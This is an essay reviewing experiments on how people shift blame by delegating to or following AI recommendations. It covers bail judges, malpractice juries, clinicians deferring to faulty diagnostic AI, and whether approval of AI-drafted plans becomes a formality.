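Participants who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve ChatGPT, perhaps because they had more guilt to avoid. This counts against the idea that selfish people simply liked using it more. Participants who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that AI offers people an easy way to offload responsibility. Since participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, the comparison can't show that it made anyone less generous.

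Early results from another project point the other way. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, from the German research centre RC Trust, reports that people chose more generously in a dictator game when they delegated to AI than when they played themselves, but that delegating reduced cooperation in three other games. Participants were more likely to delegate again if doing so had earned them more money, so they seem to have treated delegation largely as a way to earn.

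### How observers judge the delegator

An official who feels relieved may still face angry patients. In Gogoll and Uhl's experiment, impartial observers could reward or punish people for how they had delegated. The observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person, whatever the result.

Four years later, Gogoll and Uhl published the experiment with Feier, in which observers seemed more lenient. At a German university, 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles under time pressure. Each then decided whether a third person's bonus would depend on their own answers or on a delegate's. For some, the delegate was another participant; for others, it was an algorithm that the experimenters had given the same error rate as the people in the room. The third person could then raise or cut the delegator's pay by up to 40 units, with ten units worth one euro.

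Participants who lost the bonus through a machine's error gave the person who had delegated to it 12.96 units on average, while those who lost it through a person's own error gave that person 8.53 (*p* = 0.041). When the delegate was a person, the averages were 8.26 and 7.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines.

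The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. All four averages are rewards, so the typical participant did not punish anyone, even after losing the bonus. The researchers also compared each kind of delegate separately with doing the work oneself, and did not directly test whether the machine protected delegators more than the person did. Delegating to the machine had an advantage of 4.43 units over doing the work oneself, compared with 0.97 for delegating to a person. The published figures imply a *p*-value of about 0.2 for the difference between these advantages, so it could easily be due to chance.

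Delegators did not seem to expect such protection. In this experiment, 56 per cent delegated to the machine and 46 per cent to a person, a difference that could again be due to chance. Participants delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which was a good reason to let someone else's answers count in place of their own.

In an organisation, using a machine may even concentrate blame on the person in charge. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book based on experiments with 5,904 people, suggests that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command. If a deputy decides to close the clinic, the public can blame him or the official, but if software decides, the official may be the most junior person left to blame.

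### Following a machine's advice

An official who takes a machine's advice but makes the decision herself has less claim to be excused. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) measured how much advice protects people in that position from punishment. Their decision-makers could keep 100 points and give nothing to a UN carbon-offset scheme, or keep 60 and give it 40. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or GPT-4, while others read no advice.

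A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these decisions. For each combination of advice and behaviour, they could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point took three from the decision-maker. They knew who had written the advice and what it recommended, but did not read it. The table gives the average number of points they spent to punish a selfish choice.

| Advice before the selfish choice | Written by a person | Written by AI |
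|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| To be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

With no advice, average punishment was 5.41. Advice to be selfish therefore reduced punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring advice to be generous increased it by about an eighth. Both effects are modest. Leib and colleagues report a partial eta squared (the share of otherwise unexplained variation that an effect accounts for) of 0.022 for the first and 0.010 for the second. The choice itself had a much larger effect (0.195), and selfish decision-makers lost much more than generous ones.

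Whether a person or an AI had given the advice made no detectable difference. For selfish advice, the gap was 0.02 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.3. That interval leaves room only for a slight difference, so this is much better evidence than a non-significant result from a small experiment. Every judge also saw both kinds of adviser, so anyone who thought the distinction important could easily have acted on it.

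When Leib and colleagues asked about responsibility, the judges assigned less of it to an AI adviser than to a human one. On a scale from 0 (the decision-maker was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was), selfish choices that followed selfish advice scored 35.7 if an AI had written the advice and 37.8 if a person had. The difference was tiny (partial eta squared 0.002), and the judges did not pay to act on it. This may be partly because they could punish only the decision-maker and so perhaps thought less about who had advised her.

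Managers may expect the source of advice to matter more than it does. Leib and colleagues cite work by Aschauer and colleagues in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms. But choosing a human adviser over an algorithm would not have helped them avoid punishment, at least in Leib and colleagues' experiment.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments measured different things. Hüholt and Szech's participants were anonymous and no one could punish them for leaving children's health to a neural network, so they only had to convince themselves that they weren't responsible. That is apparently easier than convincing other people. In research by Dong and Bocian that Hüholt and Szech describe, participants assigned more responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing than for other people's. An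 official who used software to decide to close a clinic could therefore sincerely believe that the software was responsible, and be surprised that the patients disagree.

The studies also offered different alternatives. Gogoll and Uhl had participants choose between a human and a machine, and observers judged them on that choice. Participants preferred the human. Choosing the machine meant passing over a person who could have done the task. Hüholt and Szech never offered participants both delegates, so using the AI meant only declining to decide. The findings are compatible if people think a human should make moral decisions but would rather not make them themselves.

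Feier and colleagues' lenient observers are harder to reconcile with the Zurich receivers, who treated dictators harshly for rolling a die. Feier's algorithm got four puzzles in ten wrong, so relying on it was a little like rolling a die. Feier and colleagues suggest that a machine's failure can seem further outside the delegator's control than a person's. The delegators also earned nothing from a stranger's lost bonus, while the Zurich dictators stood to gain from the unfair result, and observers may forgive an unlucky delegator more readily than a greedy one. If so, the official has some hope of leniency, because she gains nothing from closing either clinic.

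How much responsibility a machine can take may also depend on whether people think it made the choice. In Oexl and Grossman's game, delegates took less blame when they had nothing to choose. Delegators may judge machines similarly. Köbis and colleagues' participants cheated least through a machine that followed their rules exactly, and most through one that could find its own way to make money. A machine seems more useful as an excuse when it has some discretion, or when nobody knows how it reaches its answers.

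That impression may not hold up in an inquiry. A deputy brings his own values to the choice between the clinics, but software has to be given its priorities. If the official told it to keep open whichever clinic served more patients, she settled the hard part herself. If she told it only to find the best plan, it probably used someone else's priorities, and her patients can still ask why she accepted them.

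Under the English rules, the software could only advise her, so Leib and colleagues' results are the closest guide, although their decision-makers were selfish and she is not. The results suggest that following a recommendation to close the smaller clinic would reduce the anger only a little. If the software recommended keeping that clinic open and she closed it, she could expect more anger than if she had never asked.

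## Why overruling a recommendation can be riskier than following it

Leib and colleagues found that following bad advice can reduce punishment and ignoring good advice can increase it. Advice may help someone see which option is better, but it also changes how much blame she can expect if she is wrong. An official who privately thinks a recommended plan is poor might still approve it, because she expects more blame for wrongly rejecting it than for wrongly approving it.

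### The price of each mistake

As an invented example, suppose the official must approve or reject an AI system's plan for the clinics, and she puts the probability that the plan is bad at *p*. She gets no blame for approving a good plan or rejecting a bad one. If nobody had recommended the plan, she would get one unit of blame for either mistake. With the system's recommendation, her blame for approving a bad plan falls by *s*, to 1 − *s*. Her blame for rejecting a good plan rises by *d*, to 1 + *d*, because she overruled the recommendation.

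Her expected cost is *p*(1 − *s*) if she approves and (1 − *p*)(1 + *d*) if she rejects. She therefore has reason to reject only if

*p* > (1 + *d*) / (2 + *d* − *s*).

If *s* and *d* are both zero, the threshold is 50 per cent, so she rejects any plan she thinks is more likely to be bad than good. If both are 0.5, the threshold is 75 per cent, so she approves a plan even if she thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of being bad.

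Values of 0.5 are probably too high. The effects that Leib and colleagues measured correspond to an *s* of about 0.2 and a *d* of about 0.125, which would put the threshold at about 58 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the judges in their experiment punished selfishness rather than mistakes.

People also can't blame anyone for a mistake until they discover it. If the official rejects a good plan, nobody may learn that it would have worked. With *s* and *d* at 0.5, the threshold falls from 75 to 60 per cent if people discover only half of all wrongly rejected plans. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the same imbalance in lending and in criminal courts. A judge who releases a defendant may later read about his next crime, but if she keeps him in jail, she will never find out whether he would have behaved well.

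### Why the model predicts too much compliance

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) built a fuller model of this problem in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. A judge can jail a defendant until his trial, which is the safe option, or release him, which is risky. Jailing someone who would have behaved well carries a loss of *c*₁, and releasing someone who commits a crime or misses his court date carries a loss of *c*₂. If only these losses mattered, she should release a defendant when the probability of misconduct is at most *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

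The algorithm's designer agrees with the judge about these costs. The judge hears the defendant answer questions, while the algorithm draws on a large record of past cases. The algorithm gives her only a recommendation, "jail" or "release", but she knows how reliable it is and takes that into account.

The model then adds a personal cost, which the judge pays only if she contradicts the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. If she releases a defendant against advice and he misbehaves, she loses *c*₂ + Δ₂. If she jails a defendant against advice and he would have behaved well, she loses *c*₁ + Δ₁. The highest probability of misconduct at which she will release someone becomes

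*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₂) after a recommendation to jail, and

(*c*₁ + Δ₁) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₁) after a recommendation to release.

If *c*₁, *c*₂ and Δ₂ are all 1, a recommendation to jail lowers this limit from a half to a third. Suppose the judge thinks a defendant has a 40 per cent chance of misconduct, after allowing for what the recommendation tells her. She would release him if she cared only about the consequences, but the extra cost leads her to jail him. Her estimate already includes the algorithm's information, so her added caution wastes what she learned in the courtroom.

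In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, a judge and an algorithm each receive a random number between 0 and 1. Releasing the defendant is a mistake if the numbers add up to 1 or more, and jailing the defendant is a mistake if they add up to less. If both errors are equally bad, a judge who decides alone is wrong 25 per cent of the time. If the algorithm recommends jail whenever its number is above a half, and she feels no pressure to comply, she is wrong 12.5 per cent of the time. If Δ₂, the extra penalty for wrongly releasing someone against advice, is as large as the loss from the error itself, her error rate rises to 13.2 per cent. If she never releases anyone against advice, it rises to 18.8 per cent, which is still better than deciding alone.

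McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings, giving the judge any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving her none. This can happen when the algorithm has no information beyond what she already knows, because its recommendations still make her afraid to use her own judgement.

Pressure to follow the algorithm has no effect on a judge who is certain of the outcome, because she faces the extra penalty for overruling it only if she is wrong. The pressure matters most when she is likely to make a mistake whatever she decides, and agreeing with the algorithm can then become her main consideration. The official deciding which clinic to close is in much the same position. Some patients may be harmed whichever she chooses, and the public may call that a mistake even if, as Chang would argue, neither option was better.

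McLaughlin and Spiess offer two explanations for the extra penalty. One is institutional. A bad result may lead to an audit or a lawsuit, and a doctor accused of malpractice has to show that she followed accepted practice. A manager can likewise defend a poor hire more easily if the candidate tested well. These pressures are usually stronger against risky decisions than against safe ones. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to be sued.

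The other explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The judge may compare the result of her decision with what would have happened if she had followed the recommendation. If losses count λ times as much as gains, each extra penalty is λ − 1 times the ordinary penalty for the error, so the two are equal when losses count double. She could therefore follow the algorithm too often even if nobody else learned what it had recommended. This is close to anticipated regret, in which she expects to wish later that she had followed the recommendation.

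### Withholding some recommendations

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers should account for these fears. If judges are afraid to release defendants against advice, the algorithm should recommend jail less often than it otherwise would. A good recommendation may therefore differ from the decision the algorithm would make by itself.

They also propose a neutral answer, "don't know", when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. The judge can still infer from this answer that the risk is probably moderate, and she is free to use her own information. In the example with random numbers, the algorithm should give the neutral answer for the middle third of its range if judges feel no pressure to comply. If they are afraid to release defendants against advice, it should raise both cut-offs so that it recommends jail less often.

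With a neutral option, the designer can always do at least as well as the judge alone or the algorithm alone. This guarantee is modest, since he could meet it by always staying neutral where the judge is better and always recommending where the algorithm is. A judge who overrules a recommendation despite the extra risk must have good grounds, so her overrulings do no harm on average.

Some algorithms give a risk score instead of a recommendation, but a doctor may treat a high score as an instruction to order a test. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest hiding scores near the middle of the range. This withholds information, but these scores are of little help in choosing the better option. In their example, hiding a narrow band of scores removes enough pressure to follow them to outweigh the lost information. They assume that the doctor will read a missing score as the average of the hidden ones.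 Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test how people react to a missing score, although they mention a sepsis prediction algorithm that its developers trained to output "I don't know".

Withholding a recommendation may also be unwelcome, since Kassirer and colleagues found that people who find a choice difficult tend to want one. An official who asks for a plan because she cannot decide between two clinics will not be grateful for a neutral answer, even if it leads her to a better decision.

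The case for withholding advice depends on the designer and the judge agreeing about how bad each error is. If they disagree, McLaughlin and Spiess note, extra compliance may bring decisions closer to what the designer wants. A legislature that thinks judges are too harsh could use recommendations to make their decisions more lenient.

### Kentucky's bail judges

In Kentucky in 2011, a court officer would telephone a judge within a day of an arrest, describe the case and get a decision on bail, usually in a few minutes. The officer also scored the defendant from 0 to 24 on a twelve-question checklist that covered matters such as past convictions and missed court dates. The judge might hear whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but not the exact score. That June, a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring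 money. A judge could overrule the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases from before and after the change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk score. The checklist stayed the same, and judges already had access to the risk levels before the law. After the law, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. If a recommendation mattered only because it conveyed the algorithm's prediction, the law should have changed nothing.

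That estimate may be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright therefore looked at the boundary between scores of 13 and 14. After the law, defendants just below the boundary were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get a lenient decision than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was 6.5 points, which reflected the "high risk" label and a difference in past felony convictions. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 points, which is about 40 per cent of the rate of lenient decisions at a score of 14 (16 per cent).

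To account for judges who had not used the risk levels before the law, she examined the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which implies that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. With this correction, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 per cent, in these marginal cases.

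She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who scored zero. Any judge could see that these defendants were low-risk, so the label added no information. The share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. Together, these results are strong evidence that the recommendation influenced judges beyond the prediction it conveyed.

Albright thinks it gave judges cover because, as she told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". In her model, the recommendation reduces the penalty for a lenient mistake, like *s* in the example of the official, whereas in McLaughlin and Spiess's model it increases the penalty for contradicting the advice, like *d*. She supports her reading with anecdotes. Some New York judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low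 bail in Milwaukee committed a lethal crime, a district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

But nobody measured how much blame the Kentucky judges expected. Some may have become more lenient because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because following the recommendation spared them from giving a reason. In another abstract of the work, Albright writes more cautiously that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could cover all of these motives. The recommendations also came from elected politicians, whom the public can blame, so judges might get less protection from blame if a software company had written them.

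Judges also often overruled the recommendation. The share of defendants released without having to post money rose by 15 points from 31 per cent, so judges still demanded money from more than half of the defendants whom the law favoured releasing without it. A brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018) found that similar reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people went to jail, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things, since a defendant who can pay bail goes home whether or not the judge demands it.

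The cut-off that triggered the recommendation was a political choice. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched how often judges were already lenient, but the legislature chose 14, and the same predictions could have supported either number. Whoever sets the cut-off decides how to weigh a defendant's freedom against the risk of a crime, so judges who follow the recommendation to protect themselves from blame are partly adopting the legislature's decision.

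Other evidence also suggests that recommendations affect officials' decisions. Albright describes research by Hausman on the American immigration authorities, whose release rate fell by half after they removed recommendations to release people. But the risk predictions changed at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. In earlier work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, judges gave longer or shorter sentences when someone had made an arithmetic mistake in calculating the recommended sentence.

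### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Unlike judges in Kentucky, who are seldom sued over their bail decisions, doctors face lawsuits over treatment. Some legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following an AI system's advice to give an unusual treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) with a representative sample of American adults, 1,356 of whom passed the checks for understanding and attention.

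Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

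Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries. The table gives the average ratings.

| What the doctor did | US public, 2020 | US public, repeat | German doctors | German public |
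|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, following AI | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against AI | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual dose, following AI | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, against AI | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 experiment, a doctor who gave either dose against the AI's advice scored 1.22 points lower than one who gave the same dose on its advice. Giving the unusual dose instead of the standard one lowered the score by only 0.68 points. The participants therefore cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than about whether the treatment was standard.

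Among Americans in the repeat survey, going against the AI lowered a doctor's rating by only 0.42 points. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the pressure to follow AI would grow as its use became more common, but these figures don't show this. Slight differences in the question's wording may explain part of the drop between the two surveys. The German public rated doctors who gave the unusual dose almost the same whether the AI had supported it or advised against it.

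Once a doctor has received the advice, rejecting it also means changing the treatment. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans in the repeat study rated the doctor who accepted it 5.45 and the one who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended the unusual dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, a difference too small to matter. Overruling the AI is therefore riskiest when its advice is conventional. An approver who rejects an unusual plan can defend the decision as normal practice.

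Disagreeing with AI can also increase a radiologist's legal risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. About 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, and 50 per cent did when an AI system had also missed the bleeding. When the AI had found it, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient.

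Agreeing with a mistaken AI therefore helped the radiologist only a little, much less than contradicting a correct one hurt him. In the example with the official, this would make *s* about 0.1 and *d* about a third, which puts the threshold for overruling at about 60 per cent. The translation is loose, but it suggests people may fear the extra blame more than they value the cover.

When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, telling jurors what proportion of the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise imagine that AI "gets everything perfect".

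A follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the order of work matters. In the scenario, the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist again disagreed. 74.7 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9 per cent when he had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The experiment doesn't show whether the second look or the independent first opinion made the difference. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading a scan twice would also help when the AI misses something.

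These experiments probably exaggerate the risk of disagreeing with AI. The patient always came to harm, so when a doctor overruled the AI, participants had reason to think the AI was right. Doctors who overrule bad advice usually prevent harm, and nobody sues them. A doctor who is confident that the advice is wrong may therefore be safer rejecting it, as Tobia and colleagues point out. The participants also heard no expert witnesses, who might have explained why a careful doctor would disagree with the AI.

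*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, reports that the body handling negligence claims against the English health service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, psychiatrists worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI system. But one of them thought that a psychiatrist who simply trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died, and on that view doctors have little reason to follow AI for legal protection.

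### Trust or cover

People may also follow a recommendation because they think it is right, often with good reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90 per cent of bail judges who overruled an algorithm did worse than it in those cases, and most did no better than chance. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes research in which the weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this did little to predict who would misbehave. A judge who knew of such results could follow the algorithm more often without thinking about her reputation.

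Clinicians also defer to AI when little is at stake for them. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians reviewed old images and accepted 79 per cent of the AI diagnoses that differed from their own. The diagnoses they accepted were nearly always right. Fear of blame is unlikely to explain this, because no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

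People can also keep trusting an algorithm despite evidence that it is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes experiments in which an AI system wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave these patients the treatment more often, and most did not correct the mistake when the recorded recoveries contradicted it. They also judged the treatment to be more effective for these patients, even in an experiment where it worked for nobody. A wish to avoid blame could explain their treatment choices but not this belief.

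Researchers could separate trust from cover, meaning protection from blame, by asking people for their estimates as well as their decisions. Trust changes how likely an official thinks it is that a plan is bad, while cover changes how high that likelihood must be before she rejects it. If she thinks the plan is 60 per cent likely to be bad and still approves it, trust cannot explain her decision, although a dislike of conflict or paperwork might. If the recommendation has lowered her estimate from 60 to 30 per cent, she doesn't need cover to approve the plan.

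An experimenter could also keep the AI's accuracy the same and vary who will later learn what it recommended. People who trust the advice should follow it equally often whether or not anyone else will see it, but people who want cover should follow it more often when a court or newspaper will see the record. Loss aversion complicates this test, because someone who measures her results against the recommendation would feel the same pressure to follow it in private. A more direct test of fear of liability would be to vary the legal penalty for overruling a correct recommendation while keeping the AI the same.

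In two studies cited by McLaughlin and Spiess, people followed an algorithm more closely if they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The algorithm was no more accurate when people saw its recommendation first, so trust in its accuracy doesn't easily explain the difference. Neither does a wish to avoid blame, unless people expected the order to affect how others judged them. The recommendation may instead have served as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

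Albright's evidence from defendants with a score of zero comes closest to separating trust in the prediction from the desire for protection from blame. Judges had almost nothing to learn about the risk in those cases, so trust is an unlikely explanation for the change, but either fear of blame or respect for the legislature could explain it. The mock-juror experiments show that jurors could blame doctors for overruling AI, but not how much that possibility influences doctors. Measuring its influence would require doctors' own estimates of the risk, recorded before and after they see the AI's advice, along with their final decisions.

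## When approving an AI's plan becomes a formality

Kentucky's judges heard a short summary by telephone and usually decided within minutes. An official who receives a full closure plan from an AI system has much more to read, and she may study it for a week or sign it between two meetings. An outsider can't tell which she did from her signature. To judge whether her approval meant anything, the outsider has to find out how she reached it and what she would have done with a bad plan.

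### How plan approval is meant to work

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes dividing work among separate AI systems, much as an organisation does, so that people can direct them. He was responding to a common picture in AI safety, in which a single powerful agent forms its own goals, plans in private and then acts. In his model, someone states a goal, and several AI models draft different plans. Critic systems compare the plans and help to select one. Other systems carry it out in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while others monitor the results and suggest revisions. Drexler has large jobs in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

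An AI system that hands its plan to another system has to describe it in a form the other can act on. Drexler thinks people may be able to read that description too, "with caveats", and adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection.

Suppose the official asks for a plan that saves a fixed sum and harms patients as little as possible. The drafting systems produce 200 plans and the critics discard nearly all of them, which is normal in Drexler's model. She receives one plan, with a table of costs, a map of travel times and a paragraph on risks. Her request has fixed the goal, the critics' criteria have determined what counts as harm, and whichever system wrote the summary has filtered the risks. If the critics measured harm by average travel time, they may have dropped every plan that spared the 1,200 patients who have nowhere else to go. She can still refuse the plan,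 but she can't see which alternatives were discarded.

She would have more of a choice if she received three plans that differed on something important, along with the reasons for discarding the rest. Drexler's model allows for this, but he doesn't specify where in the process a person must decide. In the comments, one reader who had assumed that people would be consulted at each decision worried that this would be slow. Another replied that people could not check such detailed plans for correctness and would need other AI systems to do it. If so, the official approves a goal and an outline, and trusts the critics with everything else.

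An official can also intervene at points other than approval. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes steering an AI agent before it acts, monitoring it while it works and auditing it afterwards. According to the paper, effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing enough of its actions, having real control over them and intervening in time. An official who can only approve or reject a plan has some control, but she may not have the knowledge to use it.

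### How to recognise rubber-stamping

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that review has become a formality, because good plans should be approved. If 95 of every 100 plans are good, a perfect reviewer approves those 95 and rejects the other five. A reviewer who rejects five plans at random also approves 95, but on average catches only 0.25 of the five bad ones. A reviewer who approves everything has an approval rate only five points higher than either of them.

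The most direct measure is therefore the share of bad recommendations that a reviewer rejects. It should be paired with the share of good ones rejected, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, call accepting a wrong suggestion *undercorrection* and changing a right one *overcorrection*. Researchers can count both because they know the correct answers, often having planted the errors themselves, but an employer usually doesn't know them. A hard choice may have no correct answer. The official can then be tested only on the parts of the plan that do have one, such as its travel times, or on whether she notices that its priorities differ from hers.

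Time is easier to record, but it proves little unless the review was so short that nobody could have read the file. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the time participants spent on the task had almost no correlation with their accuracy. They spent an average of 54 seconds on each wrong suggestion and 55 on each right one. After the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

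A third measure is whether the decision changes when the recommendation does. An experimenter can give the same file to two similar groups of reviewers, recommending approval to one and refusal to the other. If each group follows its recommendation, the file made no difference. Some influence is sensible, since a good recommendation carries information, but it is worrying when reviewers follow a recommendation against evidence they could have read correctly by themselves.

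Radiologists did this in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The 27 participants rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so even they got most of the misleading cases wrong.

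### A heart-sound AI that stops working

Dratsch's simulated product made occasional mistakes. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice a system breaking down altogether. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system offered its own classification of each recording.

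The participants had read that the system was 96 per cent accurate, but the researchers set it to be right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. There were only two possible answers, and by the last block the AI's was always wrong, so participants rejected 58 per cent of its recommendations. They accepted the other 42 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

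Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that this would help people resist bad advice, but it did not. In the last block, this group was right 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The published averages and spreads imply a *p*-value of about 0.09 for that gap, so the evidence is too weak to conclude that judging first did harm, but it shows no sign of a benefit.

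This group's first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the answers participants gave after seeing the AI's. In the last block, anyone who switched to the AI's answer was giving up a correct one. Lack of skill can't explain this switching. Participants' confidence in their own first answers began to fall sooner than their trust in the system did, although only the system was getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that when participants disagreed with a system they believed to be nearly always right, they blamed their own hearing.

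Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

Jurors in the follow-up to Bernstein's study judged a radiologist less harshly for having read the scan once without AI before reading it again with AI. The heart-sound results suggest that a hospital could adopt this routine and look more careful in court without making better diagnoses. But the trial was small and artificial. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, they could not examine a patient, and the system failed faster and more completely than most real ones would. All participants also completed the blocks in the same order, though tiredness is unlikely to explain the decline because the first answers were so steady.

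### Recommendations that come with reasons

An explanation might give physicians who defer to a bare "normal" or "abnormal" something to argue with. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of explanations on the screening of real applications to MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 experts and 156 volunteers from the programme's community, decided which of 48 health equity proposals should go through to the next round. They worked without AI in one condition, saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail the proposal in another, and saw both its decision and its reasons in a third. Each evaluator worked in two of the three conditions.

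Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on a matter of judgement, evaluators followed it 12 points more often if it gave reasons, and this was equally true of experts and volunteers. Reasons made no difference when it failed a proposal on a factual criterion. In those cases, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had its reasons. They may have been checking the reasons or looking for support for a view they already held.

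*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), the group's conference paper covering 3,002 decisions, reports that AI recommendations led to better screening than unaided judgment, with or without explanations, but that the explanations made evaluators follow the AI more often without improving their decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version as finding that only recommendations without explanations improved decisions. The explanations led evaluators to turn down more proposals that a panel of experts would have kept. The researchers say the explanations suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person spots a bad recommendation and departs from it.

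The newer version also allows a rough estimate of how much the recommendations shifted decisions. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology company Okoone, evaluators who worked alone agreed with GPT-4's unseen verdict 54 per cent of the time, while those who saw it agreed about 75 per cent of the time, whether or not it came with reasons. Seeing the verdict therefore cut disagreement by nearly half, and the similar rates suggest that the reasons mainly changed which recommendations people accepted. The bare recommendations improved decisions, and evaluators still rejected about a quarter of the verdicts, so not all of this agreement was rubber-stamping.

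Other experiments on explanations have had mixed results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent, but participants overruled wrong advice about as often with them (37.7 per cent) as without (40 per cent). *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an eye-tracking test in which users looked at the explanation and spent less time looking at the shift plan, so they seem to have read the reasons instead of checking the plan. They accepted no more of the advice than before, and some never saw the explanations.

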